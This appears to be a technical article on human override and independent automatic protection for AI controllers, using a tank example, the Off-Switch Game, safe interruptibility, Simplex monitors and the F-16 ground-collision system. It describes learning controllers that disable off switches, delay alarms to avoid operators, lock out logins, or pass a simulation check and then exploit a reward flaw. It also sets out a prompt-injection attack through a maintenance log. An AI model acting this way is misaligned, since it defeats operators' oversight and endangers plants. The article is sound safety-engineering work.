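The operator also needs measurements that the AI controller cannot alter. An independent path to the valve is of little use if the screen shows 5 m when the level is 9 m. A second level gauge wired directly to a panel would solve this, and so would a glass tube on the side of the tank that shows the liquid. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including the human senses. The plant also needs a rule for when the two readings disagree. On this tank, the operator should act on the higher one.

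Everyone has to know who is in control. It is dangerous for an operator to think the AI controller is still managing the level after a switch to manual, because then nobody is managing it. A lamp driven by the position of the physical switch prevents this better than a message from the AI controller, which could be wrong or late. The logs should also record who is in control. CISA and its partners advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who moved the valve.

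A careless transfer of control can itself disturb the process. Suppose the AI controller is holding a valve at 40% open while the manual dial is still set to 70%. Switching to manual would make the valve jump to 70% just as the operator was trying to stabilize the process. Control engineers prevent this with "bumpless" transfer, in which the idle control continuously copies the actual valve position and starts from there. Returning to AI control needs the same care, because a controller that has been adding up errors while disconnected may make a large correction when it reconnects.

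An override also gives intruders and employees a new way to cause harm. Anyone in the tank's control room should be able to press the stop button, since a false alarm only interrupts production. Taking over lets a person open the inlet, so it should require a key or a second person, and the 9 m level switch should still be able to shut off the flow. Where stopping is dangerous, an attacker could use the stop button to cause harm, so the designer would have to guard it too.

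Finally, the plant has to practise. A stop button can fail without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on a normal day. Suppose it fails once in 20 years on average, and staff discover the failure only by testing. If they test once a year, a failure lies hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the button is broken when someone needs it is about

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.025$$

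or 1 in 40. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 1 in 480. These figures are illustrative, but the method is a standard approximation for safety equipment. A full drill should go beyond the button: operators should run the tank by hand with the AI disconnected, using the separate gauge, and follow the written procedure for returning to normal.

### When a machine gains by deferring

Separate wiring removes the AI controller's opportunity to block an override. Some theorists have asked whether designers could also remove its incentive to do so. A machine can have this incentive without a built-in survival instinct. If it chooses whatever gives the highest expected score, and being switched off would lower that score, then disabling the switch is useful. This matters for the tank because a controller that manages logins may be able to lock the operator out.

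The Off-Switch Game is a simple model of the problem. A machine can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's goal is to benefit the person. The person knows whether the action will do so, but the machine has only the odds that it will.

An illustrative example shows how the game works. Suppose a proposed increase in the tank's inflow is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth

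$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

on average, while switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a faultless person, that person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

and is clearly the best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives in this game, and is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. The person's decision works as free information about whether the action is good.

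Real people make mistakes. If the person is right with probability *q*, whichever kind of action it is, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times q \times 10 + 0.4 \times (1-q) \times (-20) = 14q - 8$$

This is positive only if *q* is above 8/14, or about 57%. With a less reliable person, the machine does better by switching itself off.

That threshold looks easy to meet, but it rises quickly as the machine becomes more confident that its action is good. Keeping the same payoffs gives:

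| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to a faultless person | How often a real person must be right for deferring to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | More than 57% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | More than 82% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | More than 98% |

In the last two rows, a machine with a less reliable overseer gains by going ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also prove that a machine with no doubt about what the person wants should defer only if the person never errs. This is awkward for supporters of human override, because a better controller will have good reason to be confident more often.

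The table assumes, however, that the controller's confidence is justified. If the true probability is 0.6 and a badly calibrated controller puts it at 0.99, it will expect 9.7 from acting but get −2 on average. The controller that most needs correction therefore has the least incentive to accept it. Designers cannot fix this just by making the machine doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the machine less useful, and the loss was sharper when it had more actions to choose from. This is a concern for a controller that runs both valves and a network, because it has many possible actions.

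The researchers' own model of human error is kinder to the overseer than a fixed *q*. They assume that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, so the chance of allowing an action worth *U* is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β = 10, the person in the tank example allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 3.4. In a control room the pattern could easily run the other way, since the decisions with the most at stake may also be the most rushed.

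When the machine's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's real value, and *P*(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if those corrections came at random. Deferring therefore helps only if the person's decisions track what is good, and it helps more when the machine's guess is less certain. Giving the tank's operator an independent gauge would increase the first term, so the theory also supports that wiring.

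Later work has mostly refined the formal model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it as a game of incomplete information, in which chance determines the action's value and only the person learns it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the machine's proposal and the person's response as an exchange of signals. It keeps the main caveat that a machine has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

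The result is only limited reassurance about real plants. The model covers a single decision and assumes that waiting for the person does no harm, whereas the tank keeps filling. It also makes the person's choice the machine's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, a machine might gain by disabling the switch, learning more, and then deciding. Most importantly, the machine has to treat its goal as uncertain. An ordinary reinforcement-learning controller takes its reward formula as given, so the proof doesn't show that it would leave the operator's login alone.

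### What overrides teach a learning controller

Even an override that always works can have a side effect if the controller keeps learning, because each intervention changes the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor jobs therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner only wanted to protect the robot from rain, but has in effect changed its task.

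The same process could teach the tank's controller to avoid the operator. Suppose the controller's preferred action at 8 m is worth 10 points, but half the time the operator steps in and closes the inlet, leaving the controller with 2. A controller that counts the interventions as part of the task will value reaching 8 m at 6 points, the average of the two outcomes. If delaying the alarm keeps the operator away and yields 7 points, the controller will learn to delay it.

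Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation. Both add the immediate reward *r* to an estimate of what comes next, which a factor γ discounts because it lies in the future:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

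Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation *s′*, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken there, even if the operator imposed it. In the tank example, Q-learning would still value reaching 8 m at 10 points (ignoring the discount), while Sarsa would value it at 6, so delaying the alarm for 7 would be attractive only under Sarsa.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa does not. Sarsa needs only a small change to gain it. When someone interrupts, the update must use an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the action that was imposed. They leave open whether every algorithm can be repaired so easily, and name methods that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case.

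The proofs also depend on conditions that a hazardous plant cannot meet. For the two standard algorithms, the learner must be able to get from any situation to any other and must try every action repeatedly, including those that make the tank overflow. Interruptions must also leave it enough freedom to explore, so pressing the stop button doesn't always interrupt it. The probability that a press takes effect starts below 1 and only approaches 1 over time, which would be unacceptable on the tank.

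An operator's interventions can affect what a controller learns, so the simplest solution for most plants is to train the controller beforehand and then stop it learning. Orseau and Armstrong point out that the problem arises only when a system learns while it works. It can return if the supplier later retrains the controller on plant records, since those include the interventions.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that the safeguard has a drawback. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does so whether the changes come from a supervisor or from damage. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a small grid to a goal, and a supervisor might stop it unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and the repaired form of Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, and so did an evolution strategy, which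 searches for whatever policy earns the most reward. In another test, the agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its moves became random. The two methods that had left the switch alone drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

In another of their experiments, the agent could do a task in simulation or for real, and it could exploit a flaw in the reward in either setting. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and stopped the real attempt if the policy exploited the flaw there. Q-learning's policy tried to exploit the flaw in both settings, so the supervisor stopped it and it scored badly. The evolution strategy found a policy that completed the task as intended in simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's result despite its lower score, because it makes the faulty reward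 obvious to the supervisor. A plant that judged controllers by score alone would choose the policy that passes the simulation check and then exploits the flaw.

A designer can get the right behaviour in both the off-switch and the whisky test by treating faults and operator overrides differently in the training data. If the tank's valve sticks, the record should keep the command the controller sent, so that the controller learns how the damaged valve responds. If the operator takes over, the record should show the action the operator took, and the learning rule should ignore that someone imposed it. This requires plant logs that show whether the AI controller, the operator or a fault moved the valve.

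## The case for automatic protection outside the AI

A human override works only if an operator is present, notices the problem and judges it correctly. Supporters of automatic protection would rather not depend on this, because they assume that any controller, human or machine, will sometimes be wrong. They put the final limit in equipment that is simple enough for engineers to verify and fast enough to act without an operator. On the tank, that equipment is the level switch with its own shut-off valve.

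The main argument for automatic protection outside the AI is that the owner of an AI controller has to show that it works well, which is hard even when it does. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, explains that AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, that their decision process is opaque, and that there are practical limits to what testing a black box can establish.

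A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. Suppose the tank's owner wants 95% confidence that the AI controller makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 years. If errors occur at random and at a constant rate, the controller has to run without one for about

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{0.001} \approx 3{,}000\ \text{years}$$

and retraining it restarts the count. With the separate protection layer from the earlier calculation, which fails at most once in 100 demands, one error in 10 years is good enough. The same method then asks for about 30 error-free years, which 30 identical tanks could accumulate in one year, and about 300 successful trips in a row from the protection layer. A technician could run those trips on a test bench within days. Bench tests don't reproduce years of corrosion, so the plant has to keep testing the switch and valve after installation, but that is routine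 work.

### What functional safety requires

Functional safety depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition. The general international standard for it is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts that standard to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both treat the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve as one safety function, and both grade it by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the levels are ranges of the average probability that it fails when needed:

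| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For functions in more frequent or continuous use, IEC 61508 sets limits on dangerous failures per hour instead.

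Engineers work backwards from the accident rate they can accept. Suppose the tank's AI controller makes 0.1 dangerous errors a year and the owner will accept one overflow in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year. The protection layer may then fail on at most 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002 of demands, which falls in SIL 2. Suppose also that the shut-off valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years and the level switch once in 200. With a test every three months, the approximation used for the stop button puts the chance that one of them is broken when the level rises at about

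$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.25}{2} + \frac{0.005 \times 0.25}{2} \approx 0.0019$$

which just meets the target. Testing once a year would give 0.0075, which is still within the SIL 2 range but nearly four times too high for this tank. All these figures are illustrative.

Besides random faults, a system can contain programming mistakes, which are present from the first day and which more frequent testing does not remove. The standards therefore also prescribe how engineers must specify, write and check the software, with stricter methods at higher levels. A short program that compares two numbers can satisfy these rules, but it is much harder to see how a neural network could, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line.

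IEC 61511 also limits how reliable designers may assume an ordinary control system to be. Unless the system meets the standard's full requirements for safety equipment, they must assume it causes at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. This limit applies even to an AI controller with no recorded failures, so a plant cannot use the controller's record to justify a weaker protection layer.

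### Where the standards place AI

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. In the most demanding use, AI is part of the safety function and can make its decisions. AI can also be part of the function without making decisions, for example when it diagnoses faults, or engineers can use AI only while developing the function. In the remaining two categories, AI is outside the safety function and either can still affect it indirectly or is separated well enough to have no effect.

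The tank's AI controller belongs outside the safety function but can affect it, because the protection layer has to respond to each of the controller's errors. The controller stays outside only as long as it cannot use its control over logins to change the switch's settings.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class. The second needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. The same neural network could therefore be acceptable as a controller behind a separate protection layer but unacceptable as the protection layer itself.

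ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes good practice without setting requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them, but it was still a draft in 2025, and Adelard's March 2026 overview of current international standards includes TR 5469 but not TS 22440. Designers who want requirements they can certify against still have to start from IEC 61508 and related standards, which assume that someone has specified what the software should do.

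The consultancy Adelard treats automated supervision and human supervision as separate measures against AI failure, and says AI systems can be both effective and safe only if monitors limit them. It also recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component. It mostly assumes that the AI stops learning before deployment, because showing that every later change in its behaviour is safe would usually be infeasible.

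### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known design for supervising an unverified controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 so that engineers could safely test new, complex controllers on critical equipment. It has a high-performance controller, here the AI, and a simpler, verified fallback controller. An independent monitor decides which one controls the equipment.

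The design depends on the set of recoverable states, which are all the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. A tank at 7 m is recoverable if closing the inlet will stop the level below the rim, but a tank at 9.99 m and filling fast is not, even though nothing has spilled yet. The monitor therefore has to act when the system reaches the edge of the recoverable set, well before an accident.

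In each control cycle, the monitor predicts the state that the AI's proposed command would produce. If that state is recoverable, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over from the current state.

This rule keeps the system safe if it starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can rescue it. The monitor accepts a command only if it leads to another recoverable state, so the fallback can still rescue the system in the next cycle. If the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state it can handle. This holds however the AI chose its command, even if the AI is badly trained or under an intruder's control. It does require the monitor's prediction to be right, the recoverable set to be correct, and the fallback to work.

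Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority, the distinction Koelemij draws for industrial plants. The AI controller keeps its authority only while the monitor can confirm that the conditions for safe operation hold. The fallback does not have to match the AI's performance. It might only brake, hover or shut a valve.

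### The tank's trip level

For the tank, the simplest fallback is to close the inlet, and the edge of the recoverable set is a height. Suppose the equipment needs 25 seconds to detect a high level and finish closing the valve. At 2 cm a second, the level rises by up to 0.5 m in that time. If the sensor may also read 0.1 m too low, the highest safe trip level is

$$10 - (25 \times 0.02) - 0.1 = 9.4\ \text{m}$$

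The level switch in the earlier examples tripped at 9 m, 0.4 m lower than these illustrative figures require. Raising it to 9.4 m gives the AI controller more room but leaves no margin. In the worst case, the true level is 9.5 m when the sensor reads 9.4 m, and the liquid reaches the rim just as the valve closes. If dirt slows the valve by five seconds, the tank overflows by the equivalent of 10 cm of liquid level. A cautious designer would set the trip lower and measure the closing time at every test. If the plant has both a Simplex monitor and a separate level switch, the monitor should act first so the switch stays in reserve.

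Letting the monitor calculate the trip level from the actual rate of rise is justified only if something outside the AI limits how quickly the inflow can increase. At 1 cm a second, the same calculation gives a higher trip level of 9.65 m. But the AI controller could open the valve fully just after the monitor measured the slow rise, and the level would then rise at the faster rate during the 25 seconds.

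A lower trip level causes more needless shutdowns. Staff who see the inlet close needlessly several times a week will look for a way to disable the trip, which is worse than setting it slightly higher. A single faulty switch can also stop production. A common remedy is to fit three switches and close the inlet when at least two indicate a high level, so that one false reading has no effect. If each switch misses a high level once in 100 times and their failures are unrelated, at least two will miss it only about three times in 10,000. Failures with a shared cause would reduce that benefit.

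Control should return to the AI controller at a level well below the one that triggers the takeover, a gap engineers call hysteresis. If the AI regained control of the inlet at 9.39 m and opened it fully, the level would reach 9.4 m again within half a second, and control of the valve would keep switching between the two controllers. If the AI regains control only at 8 m, at least 70 seconds pass before it can cause another trip. This limits how often the valve cycles but does not fix whatever caused the first trip, so the plant could also require an operator to acknowledge the event before the AI resumes.

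### Limiting a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter is less abrupt than a full switch to the fallback, because it changes the AI controller's command only as much as necessary to keep the system within its limits. The filter usually uses a control barrier function to measure the distance to a limit, and it restricts how fast that distance may shrink.

For the tank, let the margin *h* be 9.4 m minus the level, and let the filter enforce

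$$\text{rise in level per second} \le 0.05\,h$$

The permitted rise gets smaller as the level approaches 9.4 m:

| Level | Margin *h* | Permitted rise per second | Effect on the AI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 m | 1.4 m | 7 cm | None, because the tank cannot rise faster than 2 cm |
| 9.0 m | 0.4 m | 2 cm | The limit starts to bind |
| 9.2 m | 0.2 m | 1 cm | At most half the maximum rise |
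| 9.4 m | 0 | 0 | The level may not rise at all |

If the AI controller keeps asking for full inflow above 9.0 m, the margin shrinks by 5% of its current value each second. Starting from 0.4 m, it follows

$$h(t) = 0.4\,e^{-0.05t}$$

so the level reaches 9.25 m after 20 seconds and 9.38 m after a minute, but never quite gets to 9.4 m. The plant keeps running, and the AI controller can lower the inflow whenever it chooses a smaller command.

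The formula ignores several features of a real tank, including the delay before the valve responds. If the valve took 25 seconds to begin closing, the level could keep rising at full speed from 9.0 m and pass 9.4 m, so the trip would still have to act. One correction is to apply the formula to the level predicted 25 seconds ahead, so that the limit takes effect at 8.5 m.

The filter also does not account for changes in the outflow. At 9.2 m it permits a net rise of 1 cm a second. If the outlet is draining the tank at 1 cm a second, the filter allows the inlet to be fully open. If the outlet then blocks, the level rises at twice the permitted speed until the filter responds. Above all, the filter depends on an accurate level measurement. If the sensor were stuck at 5 m, the filter would calculate a margin of 4.4 m and do nothing.

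The tank's filter needs one multiplication, but filters for cars or robots often have to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the difficulties. The calculation may not finish in time, conflicting limits may leave no permitted command, and small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and valves. The paper also considers blending, which mixes the AI's command with the fallback's in changing proportions. Blending makes the handover smoother but harder to prove safe, because two reasonable commands can cancel out, as when one controller steers left around a post, the other steers right, and the average steers into it.

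A designer can combine methods. Zheng and colleagues suggest restricting individual actions when the problem is local and transferring control to the fallback when it is more serious. On the tank, the filter would restrict an AI controller that fills too aggressively, and the trip would act if the filter failed.

### A pendulum and a rover with isolated computers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built the architecture on two physical machines. Each used a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts, to separate the neural network from the safety functions. The network ran under Linux in one part. The monitor and the fallback controller ran in the other, which also held the connections to the motors and to the sensors that the monitor used. The network could output a command but had no direct connection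 to the motors.

The first machine was an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep balanced upright. Its state *x* consists of two angles and two speeds. The researchers combined these four numbers into one score,

$$x^{\top} P x$$

where the matrix *P* sets how heavily each number and combination counts. They chose *P* so that the fallback could recover the pendulum from any state with a score below 1. At a score of 1 the monitor switched to the fallback, and it returned control to the network only below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose it. The fallback brought it back near the upright position, and the network then resumed.

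The pendulum needed a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the full trip from the safe side to the network and back took up to 3.98 milliseconds over 10,000 measurements. The monitor also checked how recent each command was, so a late one would trigger the fallback. With a slow AI, the system would therefore perform less well but still keep the pendulum upright.

The mathematical guarantee had a gap because a single bad command could in principle take the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one between checks. The monitor should therefore judge the predicted next state, but Nesti and colleagues used the current state because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was very cautious. They never saw the problem occur, and they found no unrecoverable states when they sampled the boundary of the set with the model's parameters varied by 5%. They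 acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that drove through a corridor about 20 m long. Its monitor measured distances with lidar (laser pulses) and defined three zones around the vehicle. It capped the speed at 1.5 m a second for an obstacle in the outer zone and 1 m a second for one in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The monitor prevented a collision when the researchers commanded the rover towards a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 m a second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

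A simulated attack doubled the speeds that the network requested, up to a maximum of 2 m a second. The rover swerved more but still finished the course, with the zones limiting its speed in the bends. The test shows that the monitor can restrain an altered command. Nobody tried to break through the hypervisor, so there is little evidence of whether it would keep a determined intruder out of the safe side.

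The rover also shows how avoiding needless stops can weaken a limit. The corridor was only 2 m wide, so the researchers made the side zones smaller than the front zone to avoid frequent false stops. They considered the smaller zones sufficient partly because the network normally commanded no more than 1 m a second, but the simulated attack broke that assumption. The rover got through without a collision, yet a limit meant to contain the AI should not rely on the AI's normal behaviour.

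The demonstrations used two small machines and too few repeated trials to estimate a failure rate. Three of the seven authors have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor. The design is still useful for the tank. If the tank's AI controller sends inflow requests to a small, isolated computer, and only that computer can move the valve, someone who controls the AI no longer automatically controls the inlet.

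### When the proof meets the real machine

A recoverable set is calculated from a model of the equipment, so the proof is only as reliable as that model. Jäger and colleagues measured how much the model's accuracy matters, using a robot designed for pavement deliveries that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. Before the robot drove, they calculated the positions and headings from which each of two fallback controllers could bring it back. While it drove, the monitor accepted a command only if at least one fallback could still recover from the predicted result.

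They first tested the method in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. In four sets of 1,000 runs, they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The monitor looked ahead by one control cycle, or 0.05 seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m, so the proof held when its equations described the robot exactly.

They then turned to a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and noisy sensors, where the same look-ahead allowed deviations of up to 3.3 m. On the physical robot, the result was worse. The table combines their tests with each fallback alone and with both, on three different curves:

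| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions by the fallback | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The fallback controllers were the same throughout. With a short look-ahead, the monitor activated them too late, because the real robot needed more time to respond than the equations allowed for. Looking further ahead fixed this in the tests, but the researchers found the right distance by trial and error. By the same statistics as for the tank's switch, no violations in 70 interventions is also compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The researchers propose including wheel slip and motor delay in the proof, so that the margin no longer depends on tuning.

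The final test used a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. In three runs over an urban course with a 0.6-second look-ahead, the fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The monitor's calculations took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle. A protective system can therefore run quickly and intervene rarely, but its designers have to test it on the real equipment.

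The tank is easier to model than a robot, since its level depends mainly on what flows in and out. But the trip level of 9.4 m is still based on a small model, consisting of the maximum rate of rise, the closing time and the sensor error. If someone installs a larger pump, the level may rise by 3 cm a second. It would then rise 0.75 m during the 25-second closing time, and the trip level would have to be lowered to 9.15 m. The proof assumed the old pump, so it would not show that the 9.4 m trip level is safe with the new one.

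### Limits that are hard to write down

A monitor can easily check a rule such as "the level must stay below 10 m". "Do not hit a pedestrian" is harder to check because the monitor must first detect the pedestrian, and recognising people is the task for which engineers use AI in the first place. Zheng and colleagues add that some properties that engineers can prove at the design stage cannot be monitored during operation. These properties may depend on future behaviour or on physical quantities that no sensor measures, or they may take too long to calculate.

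One solution is to replace the rule with a cruder one that a simple device can check. A vehicle does not need to know what an object is in order to avoid hitting it. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, extend, uses lidar and conventional geometry to detect whether any obstacle exists. Its guarantee covers an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* when

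$$y \ge kx + b$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. A taller object is therefore detectable from further away. This gives a maximum safe speed, since the vehicle must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With an illustrative distance of 40 m and braking at 5 m/s², that speed is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 40} = 20\ \text{m/s}$$

or 72 km/h, before any allowance for reaction time.

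The cruder rule causes needless stops because a simple detector does not know where the lanes are, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by letting the safety layer use the AI's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes fully for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

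Bansal and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare an AI driver alone, the earlier design and the new one, running each ten times in each of two situations. They made the AI miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the AI alone crashed every time, while neither protected version crashed. When the obstacle was near the lane but not in it, none of the three crashed, but the AI alone completed all ten runs, the new design seven and the earlier design one. The AI alone took about 10.5 seconds, compared with about 15 for the protected versions.

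The improved safety layer can also send the AI's route planner information about an obstacle, so that the planner can steer around the obstacle before the layer has to brake. The AI in the first simulator could not accept this information, so the researchers tested the feature in another simulator, where the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested the whole design in a single system.

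Safety standards normally forbid using unverified AI output in a safety layer, and the reason for that rule still applies here. If the AI wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the new design may only release the accelerator where the earlier one would have braked. Bansal and colleagues answer that a car with faulty lane detection is already dangerous, because it can drift into oncoming traffic, and that their guarantee never covered that case. They let the safety layer use only outputs that are independent of obstacle detection and exclude anything that detection relies on, because one fault there could defeat both layers.

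Their own formulas show what this costs when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault leads to an accident with probability *f*₁, an undetected obstacle does so with probability *f*₂, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability *f*₃. The chance of an accident is *f*₁ with the earlier design and

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

with the new one. For illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, that is 20% against 56%, while a car with no safety layer would have 92%. The researchers describe the extra risk as marginal, but whether it is depends on how often the two functions fail together, which they did not measure. Their guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, though it still holds for obstacles moving away. A pedestrian who steps into the road is outside it.

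The case for automatic protection is weaker for perception than for a tank, a boiler or a motor, where one or two measurements define the danger. On the tank, tripping at a fixed height already works. The AI controller could send the protection layer the outlet's drain rate so that the layer could trip later, but there would be little reason to accept the added risk.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

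The clearest field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which overrules human pilots. Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have fainted in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. The US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the system since 2014. It uses conventional software with no learned component.

The system works much like a Simplex monitor. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started an emergency recovery now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. Climbing away is nearly always safe for an aircraft, but some plants have no equivalent safe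 action. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots by the early 2020s.

Needless activations were a central design problem. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and if a system kept pulling them up, it would disrupt the mission and pilots might soon turn it off. The designers therefore made doing no harm the first priority, not impeding the pilot the second, and preventing collisions the third. The system waits until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so. This reduces needless activations but leaves little margin if the map or the predicted path is wrong. Judging this balance requires the rate of needless activations as well as the number of lives saved.

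The pilot can cancel the automatic recovery at any time, but it goes ahead if the pilot does nothing, as when the pilot is unconscious. This compromise suits an aircraft, because a pilot may have a good reason to fly low that the software lacks the information to recognise. It suits the tank less well, because nobody has a good reason to keep the inlet open at 9.4 m. The operator should therefore not be able to cancel the trip.

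## What an attacker gains by reaching the control interface

If the operator cannot cancel the tank's high-level trip, an intruder who has stolen the operator's password cannot cancel it either. This matters because an attacker can choose what goes wrong and when. A sensor that fails at random may do so while the tank is half empty, but an attacker can wait until the level is high and the control room is short of staff.

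Replacing a conventional controller with an AI controller that has the same authority does not change the worst possible outcome. A fully open inlet raises the liquid from 6 m to the rim in 200 seconds, whether a neural network or ten lines of ordinary code sent the command. A compromise can still be worse with an AI controller because the controller may read inputs that a conventional one ignores, and its owner may have given it wider authority. Tampering is also harder to find because an engineer can read a control program line by line but not a table of learned numbers.

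### What an attacker can corrupt

An attacker who controls the level signal can mislead any controller, learned or not. If the forged signal always reads 2.5 m too low, a controller aiming for 6 m will hold the tank at 8.5 m. If the inlet later opens fully, the tank will overflow in 75 seconds instead of 200. A learned component can also be vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes in its inputs that cause large changes in its output. The main defence is a second measurement that arrives by another route, such as the 9 m level switch on its own wire. Comparing the level with the valve positions also helps, but an attacker who forges those positions too can defeat that check, though not the switch.

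Text is a newer means of attack, because a conventional controller reads only numbers. Suppose the tank's AI controller contains a language model that reads the maintenance log. Someone who can edit the log, but has no access to the controller, adds a false note that the level sensor reads 3 m too high. To correct for the supposed error, the controller requests a target of 9 m when the tank should be at 6 m. The attacker could also add an instruction to the log, which the model follows when it should treat the text only as information. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Filtering the text is a weak defence, because a false note about a sensor can look exactly like a true one. A limit outside the AI works better. For example, an inner controller that rejects any target above 8 m will reject the 9 m request, whatever the log contains.

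With an engineer's password, an attacker could change the controller's goal directly. A new set point of 9.8 m would appear on the operator's display, but a smaller penalty for high levels in the reward formula would be harder to notice. If the controller has stopped learning, the smaller penalty would have no effect until the supplier next retrained it. Fixed limits on the target also help here, as does a physical key that someone must turn before the controller accepts new settings.

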